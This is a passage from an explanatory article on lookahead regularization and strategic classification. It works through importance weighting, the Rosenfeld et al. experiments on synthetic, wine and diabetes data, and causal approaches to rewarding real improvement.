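Suppose that 80% of people in the data exercise little and 20% exercise a lot, and that the shares would become 40% and 60% after people saw f. The weights are 0.4/0.8 = 0.5 and 0.6/0.2 = 3. If g has a loss of 1 for people who exercise little and 2 for those who exercise a lot, its average loss is 1.2 in the original population and 1.6 in the moved one. The weighted average over the original population is 0.8 × 0.5 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 × 2, which is also 1.6.

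#### Learning the weights with a classifier

With many features, estimating p and p′ separately is difficult. Rosenfeld and colleagues estimate the ratio instead, by training a classifier to tell original points from moved ones. They label every x with 0 and every x′ with 1, and fit a logistic regression. This model, h, gives each point a score h(x) and converts it into a probability that the point is a moved one:

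π(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−h(x)))

Because each person contributes one original and one moved point, Bayes' rule gives π(x) = p′(x) / (p(x) + p′(x)). Dividing π(x) by 1 − π(x) gives the weight, p′(x) / p(x). For logistic regression, the same division gives e^(h(x)), so the weight is the exponential of the classifier's score. In the exercise example, a point from someone who exercises a lot has a probability of 0.6/0.8 = 0.75 of being a moved point, and 0.75/0.25 recovers the weight of 3. *Inferential Evaluation of Surrogate-Derived Models under Covariate Shift* (2026) derives the general formula for groups of different sizes, which multiplies the result by the ratio of the two sizes.

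The weight is e^h, where h is the score before it is converted to a probability, as the formulas in the preprint's appendix show. The published paper instead describes h as returning a number between 0 and 1, which would keep every weight between 1 and about 2.7.

Logistic regression finds the right weights only if the true ratio has the form it assumes. According to *Efficient and Provable Algorithms for Covariate Shift* (2025), the ratio has that form when both populations belong to the same exponential family, a broad class that includes the normal distributions. A linear h is exactly right under narrower conditions, such as when the features are normally distributed and f is linear, because everyone then moves by the same amount and the spread doesn't change.

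A curved f can break this. In their synthetic test, Rosenfeld and colleagues draw x from a normal distribution and generate outcomes around the curve −0.8x² + 0.5x + 0.1. If f matched this curve, then with η = 0.75 the gradient step would turn x into −0.2x + 0.375, so the moved points would have a fifth of the original spread. As x increases, the true weight would rise to a peak and then fall. The test uses a linear h, which can't produce this shape because its weights can only rise or only fall.

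#### When the populations barely overlap

Weighting cannot supply information about places where nobody has been. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), a textbook, states the condition that every kind of case in the new population must have had some chance of appearing in the training data. Well before that condition fails completely, a few people start to carry most of the weight. Tibshirani and colleagues give a common rule of thumb for the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted people who would provide about as much information:

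(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

If 100 people have the weights from the exercise example, 80 of them 0.5 and 20 of them 3, the effective sample size is 50. For a single normally distributed feature that everyone increases by d standard deviations, the formula gives an effective size of roughly the original number of people times e^(−d²). A dataset of 1,000 people then has an effective size of about 368 if everyone moves by one standard deviation, and about 18 if they move by two. The evidence about a response therefore shrinks quickly as the assumed response grows. Rosenfeld and colleagues account for this in their bootstrap by giving each of the k models a dataset of the effective size instead of the full one. The smaller datasets make the models disagree more, which widens the intervals.

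The weights also become unstable when the classifier's probabilities are close to 1, as *Locally Optimized Random Forests* (2019) points out. A probability of 0.98 gives a weight of 49, and 0.99 gives a weight of 99, so an error of one percentage point roughly doubles a person's influence on g. *Efficient and Provable Algorithms for Covariate Shift* proves its guarantees for weights with an upper limit. Limiting the weights makes g more stable, but the weighted data then represent the moved population less faithfully.

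Rosenfeld and colleagues warn that with little or no overlap, their method may underestimate the chance of bad outcomes. The intervals of Tibshirani and colleagues are more conservative. Their procedure includes the weight of the new case itself, and the interval becomes infinitely wide if that weight is too large a share of the total. An infinite interval would be a useful warning to a designer, but lookahead training could not use it as it stands, because an infinite penalty has no slope to follow.

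#### When the model chooses its own test cases

The guarantee that Tibshirani and colleagues prove also requires the new cases to be independent of the training data. In lookahead training, f learns from the data and then determines where people go, so the new cases depend on the data. Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues (2022) study this situation, which they call feedback covariate shift, in *Conformal Prediction for the Design Problem*. Their main example is a protein engineer who trains a model on known proteins and then makes the new ones it rates most highly. The cases a model rates most highly tend to include some it has overrated, so its past errors can be a poor guide to its errors on them.

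Fannjiang and colleagues restore the guarantee by working out, for each training case, what the model would have selected if it had learned from the new case instead, and adjusting the weights accordingly. In lookahead training this would mean refitting f for every person in the data, inside a procedure that already refits it repeatedly. They also point out that this kind of guarantee is an average over cases. Intervals that are right 90% of the time overall may be right much less often for people with unusual features, and the lookahead penalty relies on each person's interval.

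### The training loop

The three models depend on one another. f needs lower bounds from g, g needs weights from h, and h needs the points x′, which depend on f. Rosenfeld and colleagues therefore fit them in turn:

1. Fit f to the data by squared error alone.
2. Use the response model to move each person from x to x′.
3. Fit h to tell the original points from the moved ones, and give each original person the weight e^(h(x)).
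4. Fit g to the original features and outcomes, using these weights.
5. Refit f by squared error plus λ times the lookahead penalty, keeping g fixed.
6. Go back to step 2 with the new f, and stop after T rounds.

Every adjustment to f in step 5 changes where people go, so g must be a function that training can evaluate at any x′, not just a list of lower bounds for the old destinations.

Training also requires knowing which way to adjust f. Suppose f is a linear model with one feature, weekly hours of exercise, and a coefficient of 4 points per hour. With η = 0.5, a person who exercises for two hours moves to four. If the coefficient rises to 4.2, she moves to 4.1. If g's lower bound rises by 3 points per extra hour around four hours, the higher coefficient raises her lower bound by 0.3 points. If that bound was below her recorded outcome, the penalty falls by the same amount. If the lower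 bound instead fell with more exercise, because data were scarce at that level or because heavy exercise did harm, reducing the penalty would mean lowering the coefficient, possibly below zero. The squared error favours the coefficient that fits the data best, and λ sets the balance between that fit and the penalty.

This calculation is why f must be twice differentiable. The destination x′ depends on the slope of f, so training requires the derivative of that slope with respect to f's parameters. For a curved model f(x) = b + wx + vx², the slope is w + 2vx. Raising v by 0.1 moves a person at three hours by an extra 0.5 × 2 × 3 × 0.1 = 0.3 hours, and a person at one hour by only 0.1. A decision tree cannot be used this way because its predictions are constant within each region and jump between regions. The gradient step would leave everyone where they are, and no small adjustment to the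 tree would change that. g must also be differentiable, but only once.

Some related methods can be trained with or without passing gradients through people's responses. Geary, Gao and Gouk (2026), in *Non-Linear Strategic Classification Made Practical*, split a parameter's effect on a classifier's error into a direct part, which holds people's new features fixed, and an indirect part, which comes from the parameter's effect on those features. Ignoring the indirect part gives a simpler method that repeatedly retrains on the latest responses. When both methods simulated responses the same way, including the indirect part gave higher accuracy on seven of nine datasets. Most of the gains were small, such as from 60.8% to 64.2% on Give Me Some Credit, and on one dataset accuracy fell from 86.0% to 64.5%.

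Lookahead regularization doesn't allow this choice, because its penalty depends on f only through x′ and so has no direct part. If training held x′ fixed while updating f, the penalty would be constant and the result would be the accuracy-only model.

The procedure is not guaranteed to converge, because f, g and h each minimize a different objective. If they all minimized the same one, no step could increase it. The procedure also ends by updating f, which leaves g and h fitted to the previous version's destinations. If f changed much in the last round, the designer should refit both before trusting the penalty.

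### Settings and cost

Rosenfeld and colleagues tested the method on invented data, on the chemistry of wines and on the records of diabetes patients. Their settings show how many choices the designer has to make:

| | Invented data | Wine | Diabetes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of cases | 25 | 178 | 442 |
| Predictive model f | Quadratic | Linear | Linear or quadratic |
| Interval method for g | Bootstrap, k = 10 | Bootstrap, k = 20 | Bootstrap or quantile regression |
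| Confidence τ | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.8 |
| Step size η | 0.75, 1.25 or 3.5 | 0.5 or 2 | 5 |
| Penalty weight λ | 4 | Varied | Varied |
| Rounds T | 5 | 10 | 10 |

λ and τ express the designer's own priorities, but the step size is a claim about how people behave, and more data about past outcomes would not help to settle it. One of the NeurIPS reviewers of the paper by Rosenfeld and colleagues complained that it did not explain how to choose η in practice.

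The same reviewer asked how much computation the method needs. The settings for the wine test allow a rough estimate. Training f takes 1,000 passes through the data at the start and 100 more in each of the ten rounds, for a total of 2,000. Each round also fits 20 bootstrap models with 500 passes each, for a total of 100,000 passes for g, although each pass may use a smaller dataset. This is trivial for 178 wines. For a lender with millions of past loans, most of the extra computation would come from estimating the intervals. Quantile regression would require much less computation than a bootstrap with 20 models because it needs only one model for the lower bound.

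## What the tests on synthetic, wine and diabetes data showed

Rosenfeld and colleagues compared lookahead training with accuracy-only training in all three tests. They measured accuracy by the typical error on held-out cases before anyone acts. They judged the induced actions by the share of held-out cases whose outcomes improved afterwards (the improvement rate) and by the mean change in outcome.

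The researchers simulated these actions by moving each held-out case from x to x′ with the gradient step and calculating the new outcome from a function, f*. For the synthetic data, f* is the curve that generated the outcomes. For the wine and diabetes data, it is another model, more flexible than f or g, fitted to the entire dataset.

### The invented curve

The first test has 25 cases with a single feature. In the preprint's appendix, Rosenfeld and colleagues give the average outcome as

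f*(x) = −0.8x² + 0.5x + 0.1

although the main text gives a simpler curve, −x². The outcome in the appendix peaks at about x = 0.31. Most cases are well to the left of that, around −0.8, so they would gain from a higher x. The predictive model f is also quadratic and could in principle match the curve exactly. With τ = 0.95 and λ = 4, the results were:

| Step size η | Training | Typical error | Improvement rate | Mean change |
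|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | Accuracy-only | 0.349 | 86% | +1.109 |
| 0.75 | Lookahead | 0.351 | 86% | +1.108 |
| 1.25 | Accuracy-only | 0.342 | 14% | −0.261 |
| 1.25 | Lookahead | 0.424 | 71% | +1.065 |
| 3.5 | Accuracy-only | 0.342 | 0% | −35.13 |
| 3.5 | Lookahead | 0.675 | 57% | +0.604 |

The accuracy-only model does badly at the two larger step sizes because people overshoot the peak, and they would do so even if the model were perfectly accurate. Suppose f matched f* exactly. Its slope at any point would be 1.6 times the distance to the peak, so a gradient step would move people 1.6η times that distance. With η = 0.75, they overshoot by a fifth of the distance and finish close to the peak. With η = 1.25, they move exactly twice the distance and finish equally far from the peak on the other side, so the average outcome is unchanged. A fitted curve that was slightly too steep would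 carry them a little further, which would account for the small average loss in the table. With η = 3.5, someone at −0.8 moves to about 5.4, and her outcome is then 21 times as far below the peak as before.

A designer who expects steps this large can protect people by publishing a curve flatter than the true one. For everyone to reach the peak in one step, the published curve's coefficient on x² would have to be −0.4 when η = 1.25 and about −0.14 when η = 3.5, compared with −0.8 for the true curve. Lookahead training need not flatten the curve that much, because it also optimizes for accuracy, but any flattening makes predictions less accurate for people before they act on them. That would explain why the typical error rose by about a quarter at the middle step size and nearly doubled at the largest.

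The improvement rates are all multiples of one-seventh, so the test set probably had seven cases, about a quarter of 25. If so, lookahead training at η = 1.25 raised the number of cases that improved from one to five. Five out of seven is compatible with a true rate between about 29% and 96%. The difference in mean change is easier to trust, because the shape of the curve predicts it.

No lookahead model in the table reached the 95% confidence the designer specified, though with only seven cases, a model had to improve outcomes in all of them to do so. Rosenfeld and colleagues say that regularization also fails at η = 3.5, even though the mean change was positive. That seems fair, since three of the seven cases did not improve and g has almost no data in the region these large steps reach.

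### The wines

The second test uses 178 wines with 13 chemical features and a score from 0 to 3, which Rosenfeld and colleagues call quality. Most features have a roughly linear relationship with the score, but alcohol and malic acid have curved ones. The stand-in f* therefore includes each feature and its square. Its typical error is 0.2.

The score may not measure quality. The widely used University of California, Irvine, dataset of 178 wines with 13 features labels each wine by which of three grape varieties it came from. If the experiment used those labels, adjusting a wine's chemistry could not change its actual score. The test can still show how the method handles a small set of correlated features, but it has no bearing on winemaking.

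The researchers used only about 30% of the wines for f and g, selected by thresholds on alcohol and malic acid. They trained on about 40 of these wines and tested on about 13. They chose this uneven sample to show what the method could do. A linear model fitted to one side of a U-shaped relationship slopes the wrong way for the other side, so this selection makes the accuracy-only model more likely to give bad advice.

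#### When every feature can change

When people could change all 13 features and η was 0.5, the accuracy-only model already led them to make fairly good changes, because it had roughly recovered the main linear coefficients of f*. Ridge regression reduced the improvement because it shrinks the coefficients, which leads people to make smaller changes.

Lookahead training increased the improvement by enlarging coefficients, but the typical error also rose. The researchers tested whether multiplying all the coefficients of the best accuracy-only model by a constant would work as well. Lookahead training achieved a given improvement with less error than this scaling did. Still, part of its success here comes from overstating how much each feature matters so that people will do more, whereas on the invented curve it probably had to understate the effect to stop people from overshooting.

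#### When some features are fixed

The results were more striking when only some features were mutable and η was 2. The most accurate of the accuracy-only models made the wines slightly worse on average and improved only about 40% of them. As λ increased, the improvement rate rose to 100% with little or no increase in error, and at moderate values of λ the error on held-out wines fell. A linear model with 13 features can easily overfit 40 wines, so a penalty that restrains it may also improve its predictions. Ridge regression applies the same kind of restraint, but adding the lookahead penalty to the best ridge model still gave a better combination of accuracy and improvement at every λ tested.

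Lookahead training made large changes to the coefficients of mutable features and sometimes reversed their signs. The coefficients of fixed features changed less, in ways that made up for most of the lost accuracy. In ordinary least squares, if a designer changes one coefficient by δ and refits the others, the average squared error on the training data rises by

δ² × (the variance of that feature that the other features cannot predict)

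Suppose a mutable feature has a variance of 1 and the other features predict 90% of it. Changing its coefficient by 0.1 then adds only 0.1² × 0.1 = 0.001 to the average squared error. If the typical error was 0.2, it rises to about 0.202. But with η = 2, the same change moves every wine by an extra 0.2 units of that feature. A coefficient of 0.05 could become −0.05 with this small increase in error, which would reverse the advice.

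The data also have to favour one direction over the other, and the researchers do not explain in detail how g found the better one. The bootstrap probably helped a great deal, because its lower bound favours features whose estimated effects stay stable across resamples.

An improvement rate of 100% is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a linear f moves every wine by the same amount. If f* were linear too, its prediction would rise for every wine or for none. A rate such as 40% is possible only because f* is curved. The increase to 100% may therefore reflect one better choice of direction, counted about 13 times. The average gains were also small, at most roughly 0.08 on the three-point scale. f*'s predictions differ from the recorded scores by 0.2 on average, so it would be surprising if gains this small had lifted every wine above its recorded score. The test more likely compared f*'s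 predictions before and after the action.

### The diabetes patients

The third test uses data on 442 diabetes patients, with ten features for each patient and a measure of how the disease progressed, rescaled from 0 to 1. The researchers drew the training and test cases uniformly, so the sample was not selected to make a linear model predict badly. The stand-in f* is the sum of a separate flexible curve for each feature, and its typical error is 0.15.

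The only mutable features were body mass index (BMI) and a blood measurement labelled s1. Rosenfeld and colleagues describe s1 as a T-cell count, though other descriptions of this dataset list it as total cholesterol.

With a linear f, the plotted models have similar typical errors, from roughly 0.165 to 0.175, but their mean changes range from about 0.05 to 0.3. Even the accuracy-only models have a positive mean change. In this test, then, lookahead training made already helpful advice more helpful, at least as measured by f*.

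Lookahead training did this mainly by increasing the coefficient of s1. BMI and s1 have linear relationships with the outcome that are similar in strength but opposite in direction, and s1 is much noisier. A noisy feature adds little to the accuracy of predictions, so accuracy-only training gives it little weight. Patients who respond to the accuracy-only model therefore barely change s1, even if changing it would help them. Lookahead training also adjusted the other coefficients to keep the predictions accurate and the intervals reasonably narrow.

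The researchers also tried a quadratic f, so that the advice could differ between patients, and used quantile regression for the intervals. They present the results as maps of BMI and s1, without numbers for error or improvement. The maps show most patients moving to regions where f* predicts better outcomes and g's intervals are narrower.

The same maps show that lowering everyone's BMI would also have improved the outcomes that f* predicts, and the linear accuracy-only model encourages this. The researchers argue that a designer has only the training sample and cannot consult f*, so training must account for uncertainty. This is a reasonable defence of the method, but a narrow interval means only that the sample gives a precise estimate of an action's outcome, and another action may still be better. Lookahead training can therefore move patients away from a change that works and towards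 one whose outcome a few hundred records happen to predict more precisely. A clinic might have strong evidence about weight loss from other studies, but the version of g in these tests learns only from the training records.

### Outcomes from a fitted stand-in

One of the four NeurIPS reviewers of Rosenfeld and colleagues' paper called the use of f* in the evaluation "too unrealistic" and could not tell how much it biased the results. The same reviewer objected that the set-up varied between datasets. Another wanted a case study showing that the method encourages better decisions in practice. A third was unimpressed by the choice of datasets but accepted that the researchers had to start somewhere.

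In their published reply to the NeurIPS reviews, the researchers pointed out that nobody can observe what would have happened to these cases, and that much other work on the problem also relies on simulation. They added that lookahead training never uses f*, which only generates outcomes for the evaluation. The reviewer who had called the evaluation unrealistic then raised the paper's score.

The reply is correct about training, but the evaluation depends on f* in a way that favours the method. f* is trained on the same kind of records as f and g, so a hidden confounder that distorts those records also distorts f*. Suppose the researchers had fitted f* to the heart data behind the Healthy Heart Score, in which moderate drinkers had less disease. A model that led people to start drinking would probably have had a high improvement rate, regardless of alcohol's actual effect on the heart.

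The wine and diabetes tests measure how well a method trained on a small sample leads people towards better outcomes, as predicted by a flexible model of the full dataset. This is difficult, and accuracy-only training did it poorly in the wine test with fixed features. A good result shows that lookahead training worked despite scarce data and a simple model, but not that the actions would improve real outcomes.

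The stand-in itself can also be wrong. The actions often move people to the edge of the data or beyond it, where few records constrain f*. The diabetes stand-in uses flexible, high-degree curves, which can rise or fall steeply outside the range they were fitted to. Rosenfeld and colleagues warn that a badly specified f* could lead to arbitrarily bad outcomes. They caution against drawing conclusions about wine or diabetes from their results, which they offer only as illustrations. They also say the method could make things worse if its assumptions fail, because it would give up accuracy for a mistaken view of how people act and what results.

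None of the three tests covers a case where the covariate shift assumption is false. Two reviewers asked how much of the gains would remain in that case. The researchers suggested widening the uncertainty intervals to allow for some change in how outcomes depend on features, but left this for future work.

The meta-reviewer considered the paper by Rosenfeld and colleagues borderline, but recommended accepting it because it was not technically flawed and all the reviewers had been favourable. The meta-reviewer worried that the paper might add to the confusion between prediction and intervention, and also thought that the mask of mutable features required the designer to already have a causal analysis. The published paper denies that the mask requires this.

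### If people take larger or smaller steps

All of the reported results assume that the designer knows η, because the researchers trained each lookahead model for a particular step size and then moved the held-out cases using the same step size. The three conditions on the invented curve therefore show what happens as people respond more strongly and the designer anticipates it, but not what happens when the designer misjudges η. The published paper by Rosenfeld and colleagues refers to a supplementary analysis of the diabetes test with a misspecified η, but its main text gives no results from it.

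The invented curve is simple enough that an idealised case can be worked out by hand. Suppose a designer expects a step size of η₀ and publishes a curve that would bring everyone exactly to the peak. If people's real step size is η, they cover η/η₀ of the distance to the peak. On average, they gain if this ratio is below 2 and lose if it is higher.

If the designer expects people to move by 1.25 and they move by 3.5, they cover 2.8 times the intended distance and finish with more than three times their original shortfall. Overestimating the response is safer on this curve, though it can lose most of the benefit. If the designer expects 3.5 and people move by 0.75, they cover about a fifth of the intended distance, which removes 38% of the shortfall. The true curve would have removed 96% at that step size and predicted more accurately. On a curve with several peaks, or when the published model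 points in the wrong direction, neither underestimating nor overestimating is reliably safe.

In the reply that NeurIPS published, the researchers suggested estimating η from data on how people had actually changed their features. With pairs of x and x′, the designer only has to find the single number that fits best, provided that η does not depend on which model people saw. A designer with an earlier version of a risk calculator might have such data if its users came back, but a lender publishing its first transparent model would not. A single number would also describe a population poorly if some people made large changes and others made none, and on the invented curve the people who take the largest steps are the ones harmed.

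Rosenfeld and colleagues released the code for their experiments, so other researchers could rerun them with mismatched step sizes or more test cases. Nobody appears to have published an independent replication, a direct comparison with a later method, or a trial in which people saw a lookahead model and acted on it.

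## Whether following the model causes improvement

Lookahead training and the wine and diabetes tests of it both rely on the covariate shift assumption:

p(y | x′) is the same for every distribution of x′

The assumption is that people with the same features have the same chance of each outcome, however they came to have those features. Rosenfeld and colleagues call this assumption strong and acknowledge that it rules out hidden confounders.

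Covariate shift, where the mix of features changes but their relationship to outcomes doesn't, is usually a milder problem than people changing their features to get a better score. If a lender opens a branch in a wealthier town, its new applicants have different features, but those features still reflect the applicants' circumstances. When applicants change their features to raise their scores, their circumstances may stay the same. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of models whose predictions change the data they are later used on, notes that recommendations for obtaining a better decision are generally meant to preserve p(y | x), the probability of an outcome given a person's features, although some research examines cases where they change it.

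### Three effects that produce the same records

In a lending example from *The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment* (Góis, Hegde and colleagues, 2026), an applicant's income might affect whether she repays, while her education might predict repayment only because education and repayment both reflect her socioeconomic status.

Suppose that education is a lender's only feature, x, and that family background, U, is missing from the records. Each quantity measures the difference from the average applicant:

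x = U + e

y = U

The variables u and e are independent and normally distributed, each with variance 1. Repayment depends entirely on family background, perhaps because wealthier relatives help with payments. The variance of x is 2 and its covariance with y is 1, so training for accuracy alone gives a slope of 1/2. Among people with education x, outcomes have mean 0.5x and variance 0.5.

With η = 6, the gradient step moves an applicant with x = 0 and y = 0 to x′ = 3. People in the records with that much education have an average outcome of 1.5 with a standard deviation of 0.707, so the 95% lower bound is 1.5 − 1.645 × 0.707, or about 0.34. This is above her recorded outcome, so her lookahead penalty is zero. But her family background hasn't changed, so after years of study her outcome is still 0 and she is no better able to repay.

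The interval is correct for people who reached x = 3 without the model's influence, so it is a mistake to apply it to her. With more records, we would only estimate the slope of 0.5 more precisely. Importance weighting would give more weight to highly educated people in the data, whose outcomes also depend on their families.

At least two other explanations would produce exactly the same distribution of x and y:

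| How outcomes arise | Fitted slope | Lower bound at x′ = 3 | True change for the applicant |
|---|---|---|---|
| y = U | 0.5 | 0.34 | 0 |
| y = 0.5x + noise | 0.5 | 0.34 | +1.5 |
| y = 0.93U − 0.2x + noise | 0.5 | 0.34 | −0.6 |

In the second row, education itself improves repayment and there is no confounder. In the third, education slightly harms repayment, perhaps through student debt, but family background hides this in the records. (For the third row to match the others, U needs a variance of 1.5 and e a variance of 0.5.) A lender could not determine which row is true even with unlimited records on x and y.

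The penalty is correct for the first row only in the narrow sense that the applicant ends up no worse off. In the third row, it does not count a real loss. Training can also make matters worse. At a slope of 0.5, about a third of applicants still incur a penalty because their recorded outcomes are high for their education. Raising the coefficient on education would move everyone further, raise the lower bounds and reduce this penalty. Lookahead training would therefore encourage people to study even longer, whichever row is true.

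### Improvement as a causal effect

The table's last column contains the quantity a designer needs. Miller, Milli and Hardt (2020), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, define the improvement that a model f brings about as

I(f) = average of y after people respond to f − average of y before

The first average is counterfactual. It is the average outcome that the same people, with the same hidden circumstances, would have if they changed their features. Miller and colleagues compare I(f) to the effect of a medical treatment, with exposure to f as the treatment. If I(f) is positive, f incentivizes improvement. Otherwise, they say that f incentivizes gaming, so their definition of gaming includes responses that do harm.

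The running example is a software company that screens job applicants partly by their contributions to open-source projects. Skilled engineers may contribute more, or contributing may make people more skilled. Contributors would be better engineers on average in either case, but starting to contribute would improve an applicant's skill only in the second.

Because I(f) is an average, it can be positive even if some people end up worse off. Miller and colleagues also define it separately for people with given features. That version is closer to the aim of lookahead regularization, which is stricter and requires confidence that each person will end up no worse off.

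A designer may prefer some real improvements to others. Efthymiou and colleagues therefore let the designer specify which features people should work on, separately from which features affect the outcome. They give the example of cholesterol, which people can lower through medication or a better diet. Both can reduce the risk of heart disease, but a doctor may prefer the patient to change her diet.

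### When a non-causal feature helps

A designer might hope to prevent gaming by leaving out every feature that does not affect the outcome. Miller and colleagues give an example in which a model uses only such a feature and people improve anyway. It has three quantities, which could stand for an engineer's practice (X), her skill (Y) and her performance in an interview (Z):

X = U₁

Y = X + U₂

Z = Y + U₃

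The three U terms are independent random influences. Practice raises skill, and skill raises interview performance, but interviewing better does not raise skill. The employer's score is Z.

An applicant can change X by a₁ and Z by a₂, at a cost of

½(C₁₁a₁² + 2C₁₂a₁a₂ + C₂₂a₂²)

If C₁₂ is negative, practising and preparing for the interview together costs less than the two would cost separately. The applicant maximizes a₂, the increase in her score, minus this cost. Her best choice satisfies two equations:

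C₁₁a₁ + C₁₂a₂ = 0

C₁₂a₁ + C₂₂a₂ = 1

Miller and colleagues set C₁₁C₂₂ − C₁₂² equal to 1, which gives a₁ = −C₁₂ and a₂ = C₁₁. Skill rises by the same amount as practice, so I(f) = −C₁₂.

For instance, let C₁₁ = 1, C₂₂ = 1.25 and C₁₂ = −0.5. The applicant practises 0.5 more and performs 1 better in the interview, at a cost of 0.5, whereas improving her performance by 1 without practising more would cost 0.625. Her skill rises by 0.5, although the employer never looks at practice. If C₁₂ were +0.5 instead, she would practise less and her skill would fall by 0.5. The past data would be identical in both cases, so a designer has to know which actions people find easy as well as what effects those actions have.

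Yan, Gupta and Lipton (2023), in *Discovering Optimal Scoring Mechanisms in Causal Strategic Prediction*, reach a similar result without assuming that two activities take less effort when done together. In their example, X₁ raises the outcome y, and each unit of y adds α to a second feature, X₂, which is used as the score. People can raise X₂ directly or by working on X₁. Their effort is limited so that a₁² + a₂² is at most 1, where a₁ and a₂ are their direct changes to X₁ and X₂. They raise their score most when the ratio of a₁ to a₂ is α to 1. When α is 10, the outcome rises by 0.995, almost the maximum of 1. When α is 0.1, it rises by only about 0.1. Yan and colleagues think this helps to explain why universities rely on recommendation letters. Doing better research may be the most efficient way for applicants to get a stronger letter, even though the letter itself doesn't make them better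 researchers.

### Why good incentives require causal knowledge

Miller and colleagues prove that designing incentives for improvement is at least as hard as finding the direction of cause and effect. They suppose there is a solver that takes any joint distribution of features and outcomes and any cost function, and either returns a model f with I(f) above zero or reports that none exists. They then show how to use this solver to find causal directions.

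Suppose an analyst knows which pairs of variables have a direct causal link, but not which variable in each pair is the cause. For a linked pair A and B, the analyst can proceed as follows:

1. Treat B as the outcome and the other variables as features.
2. Choose costs so that changing A is free, and changing anything else costs more than any prediction is worth.
3. Give this problem to the solver.
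4. If the solver returns a model, conclude that A affects B. If it reports failure, conclude that B affects A.

If B affects A, no change to A would raise B, because the proof assumes there are no causal loops. The solver then has to report failure. If A affects B, the proof assumes that some change to A would raise B on average, and a model can reward exactly that change. The right change may depend on each person's original value of A, so the proof preserves that value by adding a duplicate of A that is too hard for anyone to alter. Using the solver once per link gives the direction of every link.

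Past records do not generally reveal these directions, so no method can solve every incentive problem from past records alone. Miller and colleagues stress that their results are "not hardness results per se". The theorem poses no further barrier to someone with the necessary causal knowledge. The proof also assumes no hidden confounders, so the lender in the education example has an additional difficulty.

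The theorem concerns a solver that works for every distribution and cost function, so a designer with a particular problem may need less causal knowledge. Yan and colleagues describe a case in which all effects and costs are linear. In that case, a designer can find the best trade-offs between accuracy and improvement by publishing a series of models, without learning the full causal structure.

Lookahead regularization is consistent with the theorem because its covariate shift assumption supplies the causal knowledge. Under this assumption, the features cause the outcome and no hidden factor causes both. Past records then contain the information the method needs, but if the assumption is false, training would not reveal the error.

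### Learning from responses to several rules

Shavit, Edelman and Axelrod (2020), in *Causal Strategic Linear Regression*, reply that a decision-maker can go beyond past records by publishing different rules as experiments and observing what happens to people who respond to them.

They use a linear setting with the following parts:

- x is the full list of a person's features, including some that the decision-maker cannot see.
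- V is a matrix that keeps the visible features and sets the hidden ones to zero.
- a is the list of efforts a person makes, such as taking a driving course or buying a car.
- M is a matrix that converts efforts into changes in features, so that x becomes x + Ma. One effort can change several features, including hidden ones.
- ω* lists the true effect of each feature on the outcome, so that y = ω*ᵀ(x + Ma) plus random noise.
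- ω is the published rule, which gives each person the score ωᵀV(x + Ma).

The superscript ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row, so that multiplying it by another column gives a single number, the sum of the products of their matching entries.

People choose the effort that maximizes their score minus a cost of ½‖a‖², half the sum of the squared efforts. An extra unit of effort adds the matching entry of MᵀVω to the score and costs a. The two are equal when

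a = MᵀVω

Substituting this into the outcome gives an average change of

ω*ᵀMMᵀVω

This is the product of ω with another list, VMMᵀω*. Outcomes could rise without limit if the weights in ω could, so Shavit and colleagues require the sum of its squared weights to be at most 1. With that limit, the product is largest when ω points in the same direction as the other list. The rule that maximizes outcomes is therefore proportional to

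VMMᵀω*

From right to left, ω* indicates which features matter, Mᵀ converts this into the value of each kind of effort, M converts those efforts back into features, and V keeps the features the rule can use.

#### A car insurer's experiment

Shavit and colleagues give the example of a car insurer that can see whether a customer owns a car, drives a minivan or has a motorcycle licence, but not how defensively she drives. Only the licence and defensive driving affect the outcome. Each unit of either raises it by 1, and a higher outcome means lower accident costs. Buying a car adds 1 to ownership and 2 to defensive driving, because people protect a new car. Learning to ride a motorcycle adds 1 to the licence feature but subtracts 2 from defensive driving, because it makes people more reckless.

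The insurer knows none of this. It begins by publishing a rule that rewards nothing and recording the average outcome. It then publishes one rule for each visible feature and subtracts the first average from each result. For the numbers in this example, the formula gives these results:

| What the published rule rewards | Change in average outcome |
|---|---|
| Owning a car | +2 |
| Driving a minivan | 0 |
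| Having a motorcycle licence | −1 |

These changes are the entries of VMMᵀω*. Scaled to the permitted size, the best rule has weights of about 0.89 on owning a car, zero on driving a minivan and −0.45 on having a licence. It raises the average outcome by 2.24. A rule that used the true effects of the visible features would reward only the licence and lower the average outcome by 1. Knowing the effects of visible features is therefore not enough to choose a rule that improves outcomes when people's efforts also change something hidden.

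With d visible features, the method takes d + 1 rounds, which the insurer can run at the same time on separate groups of customers. The method needs no prior knowledge of M, ω* or the number of hidden features. But some people receive worse advice than they otherwise would; in this example, customers who see the licence rule become more dangerous drivers. Shavit and colleagues also warn that predictions become much less accurate during the experiment, that new people must arrive in every round, and that the method suits outcomes that appear fairly soon after the decision.

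The calculation adds up responses to single-feature rules, but a rule with several weights may produce a different pattern of effort from that sum. Efthymiou and colleagues find that when people are uncertain about a model or about how features affect one another, they favour features with high expected importance and low variance. An insurer could check for such a difference by publishing the combined rule to one more group before adopting it.

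Yan and colleagues discover the causal structure by publishing successive rules that each reward one feature, then checking which relationships between neighbouring variables change. With n features, this takes n rules. The method also requires the analyst to know which variables are directly linked, and it assumes that people understand the causal structure and that there are no hidden common causes. Researchers are also applying experiments of this kind to related problems. *Strategic Causal Policy Learning with Manipulable Eligibility* (2026) discusses work by Munro (2025), who uses a sequence of experiments to decide who should receive a treatment when people respond strategically.

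### Published rules as instrumental variables

Harris, Ngo and colleagues (2022), in *Strategic Instrumental Variable Regression*, also learn from changes in the published rule, but they want to recover the true effect of each feature. They use the rule as an instrumental variable, which is something that shifts a feature without otherwise affecting the outcome. It has to meet three conditions:

1. The rule influences people's features.
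2. The rule influences outcomes only through those features.
3. The rule is independent of people's hidden characteristics.

The decision-maker can satisfy the third condition by choosing the rule at random. In the education example, suppose the lender shows a slope of 0.4 to half its applicants and 0.6 to the other half. With η = 6, the first group adds 2.4 units of education and the second adds 3.6. Random assignment makes average family background about the same in both groups, so any difference in their outcomes comes from the extra 1.2 units. Dividing the difference in outcomes by the difference in education gives the effect:

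| How outcomes arise | Difference in outcomes | Estimated effect of education |
|---|---|---|
| y = U | 0 | 0 |
| y = 0.5x + noise | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| y = 0.93U − 0.2x + noise | −0.24 | −0.2 |

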